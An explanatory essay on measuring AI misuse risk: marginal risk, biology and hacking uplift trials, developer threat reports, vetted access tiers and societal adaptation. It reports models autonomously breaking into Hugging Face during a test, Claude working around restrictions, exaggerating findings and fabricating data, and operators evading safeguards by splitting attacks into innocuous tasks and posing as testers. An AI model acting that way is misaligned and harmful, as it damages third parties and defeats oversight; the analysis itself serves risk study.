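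The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects to the whole marginal-risk approach. It calls the approach anti-cooperative, because developers ought to coordinate so that nobody builds AI with unacceptable risks. It also argues that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk is, as a first approximation, only three to ten times smaller than the total. If AI as a whole had a 10% chance of causing human extinction, a company responsible for a tenth of that would still impose a 1% chance, which few people would call acceptable.

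For misuse, dividing the total in this way probably overstates what a single company adds. Suppose five companies sell identical models with the effects in the table at the start of this section. If one withdraws its model, attackers use another, and expected successes stay at 0.35. Each company's marginal risk over rival models is therefore zero. But if all five withdrew, expected successes would fall to 0.21, so together they are responsible for an increase of 0.14.

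This makes the objection about cooperation stronger than the one about numbers. A rule that excuses each company separately would excuse all five, even though they could remove the added risk by acting together. It would also put the whole burden on the company that released first, since only its model added risk at the time.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can weaken its safeguards, but the least careful developer can still lower the standard. If safeguards normally block 90% of misuse and a newcomer's block only 10%, a company could drop to 15% and still be more protective than the newcomer. OpenAI would also have to judge that weakening its safeguards did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, which is easier to argue once the newcomer's model is available.

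Companies also have a reason to understate their own effect. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had kept both its old commitment to pause and the exception for competitors, it would have had an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They still prefer the new policy because it is honest about what the company will do, but they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open.

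Public reporting makes it harder for a developer to use such a claim as an excuse. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to what other developers' models already do. Readers of its Risk Reports should therefore learn both the total risk and Anthropic's contribution, although they still depend on Anthropic's own assessment of each. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. A third party could consider the five companies in the example together and hold them responsible for the full 0.14.

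## What uplift experiments have found and what they hold fixed

The success rates in the earlier examples were invented. Real ones have to come from uplift studies, which researchers often run as trials. Companies and research groups published several such trials in 2026, and their results vary widely by type of task.

### How a trial works

Researchers first decide which kind of attacker they are worried about and recruit people with similar skills. For a threshold about novices, these may be undergraduates with little laboratory experience. The researchers then usually assign participants at random to groups, called arms, because people who chose to use the model might also be better at the task. One arm typically gets the internet without AI, and the other gets the internet plus one or more models. The internet-only arm is the baseline, so researchers have to block chatbots and AI search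 answers there.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they give them a stand-in task, such as doing harmless laboratory work that requires some of the same skills, answering difficult questions, or writing a plan for experts to grade. In computer security, the task can closely resemble a real attack, because people can attack a test network without hurting anyone.

The researchers also decide what counts as success, preferably before they see any results. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and report only the best one. Graders shouldn't know which group produced the work. The researchers set a time limit too, which has ranged from a few hours to eight weeks.

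Two early trials, both published in 2024, tested only planning and found little uplift. RAND assigned 15 small teams to plan biological attacks, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were, meaning that chance could easily explain the gap. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the gain over internet access as mild at most and not statistically significant.

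### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what was then the largest trial of novices in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Both groups first had four hours of training in using language models.

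The participants worked on five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. Participants got goals rather than instructions, and had to work out which supplies and equipment they needed. They could try each task as often as they liked, but they worked alone, and the researchers blocked email and messaging.

The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial therefore found no gain on this outcome, but its results are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

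The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of people to finish with the internet alone and 40.4% with models, but far fewer did. At the low rate they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% compared with 62.5%. However, the researchers made several such comparisons and tested only for improvement, which weakens this evidence.

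The clearest difference was in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of people with models than without reached that step. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people advance. From the combined data for all five tasks, they estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the combined analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

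### Written and computing tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on tasks done on a computer ("in silico"). They used eight sets of difficult biology problems relevant to misuse. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, who had a science or engineering background and could program, worked on longer computing problems, either with models throughout or without them throughout. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

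Novices with models got a little over 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for novices with the internet alone. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.5.

The average scores varied widely between tasks:

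| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A design task done on a computer | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight sets in which models did not help. The researchers had given both arms the published paper the task was based on, which probably removed much of the difficulty. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake.

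In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models beat experts without models on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The written results also come from just ten people, a few of whom found that some of the questions were online. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one test for that reason.

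On most of the tests, the best model alone scored higher than novices working with models. On a molecular biology test, for example, a model alone scored 49.2% and the assisted novices scored 25.3%. The novices apparently didn't know how to get the best out of the models, or when to trust them.

### Why the two results differ

The tasks probably explain the gap better than differences between the models, since participants in both trials could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A model can answer a multiple-choice question by itself, so the novice only has to copy the answer. In a laboratory, the novice has to turn advice into action and notice when something looks wrong. This takes tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and can hardly learn from text. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model,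 perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique instead of only describing it.

Novices may also fail to recognise bad advice. In one of the harder laboratory tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models made their first supply requests sooner than those without, but they asked for the right materials at about the same rate.

The choice of outcome also matters, because a trial that counts only people who finish every task can miss a real improvement in each one. Zhang and colleagues could count every correct answer, whereas a participant in the laboratory trial had to succeed at three tasks to count as a success. Suppose a model raises the chance of success at each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 12.5%. With 77 people in each arm, that would be about 5 completions against 10, a difference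 too small to be statistically significant.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. This is a good reason not to treat a lack of training as a firm barrier. But it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and biology may need different skills. It also does not show how many people try to learn such skills and fail, whereas a trial records failures as well.

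### Trials by developers

Few developers had reported trials with human participants by mid-2025. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Anthropic had given groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The list apparently did not count OpenAI's trial of GPT-4.

A year later, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights published a much larger experiment, in which 527 people wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most had taken only a little coursework in the relevant science. One group had a search engine, and a second had an unreleased frontier model from the start. A third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts then graded the plans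 without knowing which ones involved the model.

Amazon's safety framework did not define how much uplift counts as "material", so Gupta and colleagues set a threshold. For both new and revised plans, the model had to produce a statistically significant improvement in some score of at least 10% of that score's range. By this standard, the model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and in repeat tests the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

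The experts also judged that the model's instruction matched an expert teacher's in 19% of cases for biological weapons and 69% for chemical weapons, though neither area showed material uplift. A company that looked only at the quality of the model's answers would have overestimated how much the model helped beyond a search engine.

Anthropic tested more highly trained people for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a known virus. Graders checked for 18 mistakes, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the group with only the internet, but that group had only six people.

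Small groups make such averages unstable. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 mistakes, fewer than people using its successor. They had the same 16 hours but could spread them over four days instead of three. No one in the Mythos Preview trial wrote a complete protocol. In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe, and the graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

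The newest of the developers' trials appears in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Twenty novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used the company's model, Beam, which anyone can download, and ten used a rival open model, Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

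Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial had no internet-only arm, so it could compare Beam with a rival model but not with older tools. The many zeros still suggest that most participants gained little, since nobody could have scored lower without a model. Some of the zeros may have come from refusals rather than inability, as Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests in a separate test. The one high score may have been luck, but if one novice in ten can get that far, that result matters more than the average.

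### A trial on hacking

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also published in November, describes a trial with 40 penetration testers. The researchers paired testers with similar experience and gave each person eight hours to attack a separate copy of the same test network. One member of each pair could use a coding agent that ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while the other could not use any language model.

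Thirteen of the 20 testers with the model found weaknesses in the internal part of the network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. Testers with the model reported an average of 15.3 findings, and those without it reported 5.6. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with the model had both more findings and a higher score, but the highest individual score went to a tester without it.

An uplift of 50 percentage points is large, and the testers had to carry out their attacks instead of describing them. However, all 40 testers gained a first foothold in the network, so they were clearly more capable than the four criminals in the hospital example. The uplift for a group of beginners might be larger or smaller.

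Testers could also get further with the model than it got alone. When Yu and colleagues let the same model work by itself, it produced 22 findings but never got into the internal network. It kept working on one promising application. When a tester's attack on the same application stalled, the tester told the model to try another and got further in. But in the biology tests, novices often did worse than the model would have done alone. Uplift therefore depends on whether the user knows enough to correct the model.

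### What the trials hold fixed

Researchers give participants a goal and often pay them to pursue it. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and did not let participants study the tasks at home. An attacker might read every evening for a year or lose interest after a week. Gupta and colleagues tried to make their exercise more realistic by giving each participant a page about an imaginary attacker's life, radicalisation and motives. This may have made their plans more realistic, but the participants were still working from motives they had been given.

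Nobody tries to stop the participants either. The laboratory trial provided a fully equipped laboratory, so no supplier could refuse or report an order. In Amazon's trial, experts only estimated how likely security forces would be to stop each plan. Yu and colleagues scored their testers on what they found and how far they got, not on whether a security team would have noticed.

Several trials also use models without safeguards, to measure the most the models could do. Zhang and colleagues kept the safeguards in place, but 89.6% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting around them. Some participants' experience in testing language models may partly explain this, but the result still suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 would not have reduced the measured uplift by much.

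Trials of groups and long projects are rare. RAND used teams, but most later researchers had people work alone. In a group, one member could do the computing and another the laboratory work, so they might succeed where each would fail alone. Eight weeks is long for a trial, but a weapons programme could last for years. The laboratory trial also excluded anyone with much experience, although *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

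Trials are also too small to detect rare successes. In the invented example with 1,000 novices, the model raised their chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. A trial of that model with 77 people in each arm would produce, on average, fewer than one success with it and almost none without it. In about 43% of such trials, nobody in either arm would succeed, and the researchers would report no difference even though the model had made success ten times as likely.

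Finally, trials take so long that the models tested are old by the time the results are published. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such work can take months to plan and run. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025, and their paper is dated February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 while their participants were still in the laboratory. Developers can test a model before its release if they limit the trial to a few people and a few days, as Anthropic did with its six-person control group, but then chance has a larger effect on the result.

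Some of these limits make uplift look larger than it would be in practice, and others smaller. An equipped laboratory and the absence of police probably inflate success rates in both arms. Short deadlines and inexperienced users probably hide some of the help a model could give. Nobody knows whether these errors roughly cancel out, so a trial's result is better treated as evidence about one group and one task than as an estimate of the danger to the public.

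### The zone of ambiguity

Developers therefore have little evidence that settles how much risk their models pose. In February 2026 Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results. Anthropic added that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

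The report on Beam describes a knowledge test and a trial with novices that suggest different levels of risk. Reflection AI gave 13 open models a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens. All of them beat the expert biologists' reference score of 31%, and Beam scored highest, at 61%. But in the trial, nine of the ten novices who used Beam scored zero on their plans.

One reply is that a company can take precautions before it has a clear answer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background develop weapons. OpenAI's early restrictions on Astra were a similar precaution.

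The reply is convincing when safeguards impose little burden. Anthropic said the burden of introducing its stronger protections was reasonable. If going without safeguards carries even a small chance of an epidemic, it makes little sense to wait a year for a trial that may not settle the question. Filters hinder some legitimate biologists, but a company can exempt them, and it can relax a filter later if better evidence shows that it isn't needed.

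It is harder to adopt safeguards as a precaution when the next level costs much more. Anthropic thinks some of the measures it once planned for more capable models may be impossible for one company to carry out alone. A company can't take such steps every time it is unsure, so it still has to judge whether a model has crossed the higher threshold.

Whether a model meets a threshold can depend heavily on interpretation, as it did with Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Under the policy in force in April 2026, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" teams backed by experts. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did. It took the threshold to mean something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet it. The July version of the policy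 is worded close to that interpretation.

In June, Anthropic decided that a later model, Mythos 5, had not crossed the threshold either, but said the judgement was much less clear than before. It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the next version, found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mostly on exercises in which people probed the model and found its judgement, ideas and technical guidance lacking. The decision about the higher threshold therefore depends heavily on slow tests with human participants.

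Acting as a precaution also does little to persuade other companies and governments. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would convince them to act too, but it now says that its own uncertainty makes for a weak case. A rival that prefers not to act can cite the largest laboratory trial, in which 5.2% of people with models finished, compared with 6.6% of people without them.

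## What happens to the attacker's intent

The older taxonomies mostly defined misuse by a person's intent. In capability tests, including uplift trials, researchers assume malicious intent, however few people may have it.

### Assuming that somebody will try

Developers have good reasons to leave intent out of pre-release tests. They can't infer it from a request, because criminals and penetration testers may ask for the same thing. An unreleased model also has no outside users to study.

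A widely used model will also have some users with bad aims. Suppose one person in 50 million would use a model to attempt mass murder. A specialised program with 1,000 users would almost certainly have no such user. A chatbot with 200 million users would have about four, and if its users were a random sample of the population, the chance of having none would be under 2%. A malicious user is therefore a realistic assumption for a product of that size.

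Intentions can change too. A model's published weights stay available to people who become dangerous years later. A better model may also lead someone to attempt a plan they had given up as hopeless, because it now looks feasible.

The risk also depends on how many people try to cause mass harm. If very few want to, the attempt rate may affect the risk more than uplift does, and strict filters would hinder thousands of biologists while stopping almost no attackers.

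People who want to cause mass harm may rarely have the patience or training to use a model's help. This limits misuse, but the protection weakens as models do more of the work and attackers need less skill.

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can estimate how many people would try. A short list of past attempts to start an epidemic could mean that hardly anyone wants to, or that some people wanted to but never began because they expected to fail. A capable model might change what those people do. People attempt fraud, hacking and propaganda every day, so there is no such doubt about their intent. Leaving out intent therefore makes little difference to an assessment of cyberattacks, but it can make an assessment of biological weapons wrong by a very large factor.

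### What companies learn about their users

Once a model is released, its developer can study how people use it. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that relied on Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Staff spent ten days mapping the operation and closed the accounts involved as they found them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not present the evidence.

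The group's operators targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Their software split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave the jobs to copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning to breaking in.

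The operators got around Claude's training against harmful behaviour by lying about their intent. Anthropic eventually detected them because the activity went on for so long. Their purpose was easier to recognise from the whole campaign than from any one request, which is a good reason to monitor accounts as well as train models to refuse.

The case is weaker evidence about uplift, because the share of the work Claude did doesn't measure how much it added to what the group could do without it. The group was well resourced and relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, so it might have broken into the same organisations without Claude, given more staff and time. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the operators had to check its results. A case involving a professional team is also weak evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that less experienced groups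 could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind, though that conclusion may well be true.

The people behind two influence operations that OpenAI reported in October 2026 were more open about their aims, at least with ChatGPT. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts seemed to use it mostly to write reports on their work for unspecified superiors. OpenAI could read what the operators claimed to have achieved and check whether they had. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* starts each case with the actor and ends with the impact, much as a police analyst would.

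*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two operations in which much of the work took place outside the model. The Russian operators ran a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They apparently used an invented person to control it and hired local staff who didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been these employees' own research. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

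The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to small and midsize publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 such articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, draft the pitches to editors, and write batches of social media comments, which few people seem to have noticed.

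OpenAI found that campaigns placing stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those relying on fake accounts. This difference came from false names and editors' trust, so a test of how persuasive ChatGPT is would have revealed little about it. OpenAI compared the two operations to complex ones from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The comparison gives some support to OpenAI's decision to deal with political manipulation mainly by monitoring users, though nobody measured how much labour the model saved.

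Other cases fit the same pattern. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts in Russia that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described scams and influence operations that all used AI-generated content but had very different results.

### The misuse nobody caught

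Companies can report only the misuse they detect. The online malware library Malpedia lists 37 numbered groups under a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. The total number of groups misusing Claude would be 74 if Anthropic caught half of them, and 740 if it caught one in twenty. If the list is longer next year, outsiders won't be able to tell whether misuse grew or detection improved.

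The groups that a company catches are also unlikely to be typical, because a campaign that sends thousands of requests is easier to notice than a person who asks six careful questions over a month. That person might be planning a biological attack, so a report that includes no such case is only weak evidence that none occurred.

Each company also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how the spies used Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that threat actors increasingly seemed to use several companies' models. One group, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that it apparently meant to make with other models. If people run an open model on their own computers, there may be no company that can see how they use it.

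Threat reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens and of how it works. Capability tests don't measure how often people attempt it, and threat reports can give only a minimum.

### Access by person

OpenAI now varies what its models will do according to who is asking. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* argued that cyber risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. It added that safeguards could not wait for a single future threshold, even though OpenAI's own framework relies on thresholds.

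The company had started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February and was now expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend important software. Approved users get models that are less likely to refuse security work that could serve either attack or defence. Users who give more proof that they are defenders can apply for higher tiers. In April the highest tiers offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses less and can help analyse a program without its source code.

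Individuals have to show a government ID and pass a bank-style identity check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey to log in, which makes an approved account harder to steal. Anyone without a passkey goes back to ordinary access.

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in August OpenAI also added Blue and Red tiers to Daybreak, its project for defensive security work. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities through Daybreak Blue after first giving them to a small group of testers. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. The company also gave its monitoring of high-risk users more context, which should make it harder to hide an attack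 by splitting it into innocent-looking pieces.

The same model can help one person a lot and another very little, depending on their access, so anyone reporting an uplift figure has to specify the kind of access. For instance, OpenAI's published test results for Astra's cyber abilities reflect access through Daybreak Blue rather than the version most customers use.

### What vetting costs

According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI's monitoring may also interrupt people who aren't doing security work, especially if they leave an agent running for a long time. ChatGPT may ask these users to review an action before it continues, but when software calls the model directly, the task stops.

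Hugging Face ran into this problem while responding to a break-in by OpenAI's agents, which happened during a test. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. Hugging Face was the victim, but it looked too much like an attacker. A check carried out in advance might have solved this, but many organisations won't think of applying for one until after a break-in.

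Vetting also lets in some attackers and turns away some defenders. If 10,000 people apply for access and 20 are attackers, a check that rejects 90% of attackers and 5% of defenders would let in 2 attackers and turn away 499 defenders. A stricter check that rejects 95% of attackers and 15% of defenders would let in 1 attacker and turn away 1,497 defenders. Almost everyone either check rejects is a defender, because so few applicants are attackers. But an attacker who gets through is more dangerous than one with an ordinary account, because approved users face fewer refusals.

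An identity check confirms who someone is but doesn't reveal their intent. Such a check would have made posing as security staff harder for the spies, but a state can set up a real company with real employees. The people at the Social Research Center could presumably have shown genuine documents and truthfully described their jobs. An approved defender may also change sides or sell access to an account.

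It is also unclear who should decide. OpenAI wrote that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wants clear, objective criteria and more automated checks. This is better than relying on personal contacts, but OpenAI still writes the criteria, and it chose Astra's first testers. Forlini reports that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. A small hospital without a security team would probably find it harder than a large security firm to prove that it deserved access.

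Some rules apply to whole countries. OpenAI's ban on access from Russia excludes hospitals as well as propagandists, and the propagandists got around it with VPNs, which hide a user's location. Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. A defender handling confidential data may not want OpenAI to keep any record of it, but the company may limit its more permissive models where it can't see how people use them. Outside review of the criteria and of rejected applications would make the system fairer, but it would not remove this conflict.

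### Harm without a malicious person

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a routine safety test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software. It had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model then planned and carried out an attack on Hugging Face's systems by themselves. OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later.

None of OpenAI's staff appears to have wanted this. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins said that hacking a website is a crime only if you do it "knowingly", though he thought the law on hacking by AI was still unclear. Of the four ways to assign blame that King and colleagues compared, the one based on recklessness or negligence seems to fit best.

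Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described how Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions, in some cases on websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

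A list of malicious actors does not cover these cases. Hugging Face had to deal with an intruder, but the closest thing to an attacker was a researcher running a test, whom the police would have had no reason to watch. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out accidents, so it would be unfair to call this gap a mistake in their report.

A measure of uplift misses cases where a model misbehaves on its own, because no person was attempting the harmful task. A capability threshold does better, because a model that can break into well-protected systems might do so whoever is using it. But a threshold doesn't show how likely a model is to misbehave in this way.

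Researchers have to test that tendency separately. After the break-in, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, although a model that recognised the test might behave better than it would elsewhere.

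Controls on users would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, because the users were OpenAI's own staff. Trusted access could make such accidents more likely if it removes safeguards that also restrain the model. After running tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the attack.

Developers have responded by checking whether the model is doing what somebody authorised. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra looks for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task automatically. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a specialised security model, introduced in November, that the company trained to stay within the scope researchers set. These measures should help when a model exceeds an honest user's instructions, but they would do much less against the spies who used Claude in 2025, because those spies wanted it to follow their instructions.

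## How defenders and society adapt

When a new kind of attack appears, its likely targets usually adapt. Software companies release fixes faster, and banks change how they check payments. Governments may also pass laws. These changes can outweigh the help a model gives attackers, as in the earlier example where better defences halved every success rate. But they can also come too late, or protect only the organisations that can afford them.

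### The balance once both sides adjust

Brundage and colleagues devoted a late chapter of their 2018 report to the longer run, when attackers and defenders would both have had time to adopt AI. They thought the balance between them would depend on how easily attackers could get the technology, what defences AI made possible, and how widely those defences spread.

Spam filters and malware detectors already used machine learning in 2018, but *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published that year, warned that AI would not solve every problem for defenders, particularly outside digital security. Defences also spread at very different rates across domains. An email provider can improve one filter and protect hundreds of millions of people overnight, whereas each stadium has to buy its own protection against drones. The paper forecast more attempts at misuse but did not predict whether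 attackers or defenders would gain the advantage.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who also helped write the report, addresses part of this problem. It examines what happens when both sides put more into the same conflict, rather than the more common question of whether a technology favours attack or defence. This matters for AI because AI often lets people do more of something they already do, such as searching for software flaws. In the paper's models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

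A small army can't guard all of a long border, so a slightly larger invading force can get through a gap. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, further growth in both armies makes a breakthrough harder.

A simplified version of the cyber case shows the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently with equally good tools, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each side has a probability p of finding any given flaw, then:

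chance that the attacker has at least one unfixed flaw = 1 − (1 − p × (1 − p))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has an unfixed flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better search tools therefore make the program less safe at first and safer later, but the later gain depends on the defender fixing the flaws it finds. If the defender fixes only half of them, every improvement in the tools helps the attacker, and when the tools find 99% of flaws, the attacker has an unfixed flaw 99.9% of the time. Programmers also keep adding new code with new flaws, so defenders have to keep searching.

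### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Fixing software is only one form of adaptation. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking its existence and spread as given. They compare it to climate policy, where cutting emissions deals with the cause and adaptation reduces the damage from the warming that still happens. They want adaptation to complement restrictions on models, and give three reasons why restrictions alone are not enough.

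Training a model to a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government that tried to control every model above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise a growing number of small developers, and eventually perhaps individuals.

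Safeguards can also fail. Some developers release models without them, small teams can cheaply remove them from open models, and jailbreaks get around many of the others. Weights can leak too, as those of Meta's Llama did a week after the company offered the model to researchers. More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective, but further training might undo it.

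Finally, restrictions hinder good uses too, which is the tradeoff Anderljung and Hazell described.

The argument about cost applies mainly to older capabilities. Only a few companies can build the strongest models at any one time, so restricting those models can still delay a new danger, even if it can't prevent it permanently.

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into stages, much like the Misuse Chain. Somebody uses a model, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. Defence reduces the initial harm if somebody tries anyway, and remedy limits the wider impact if the attempt succeeds.

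One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. To avoid an attack, governments could agree to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and get better at detecting intruders. To defend against one, grid operators could use AI to find and fix flaws, and share warnings with each other. To remedy the harm, hospitals could keep backup power, cities could rehearse restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme could spread the costs.

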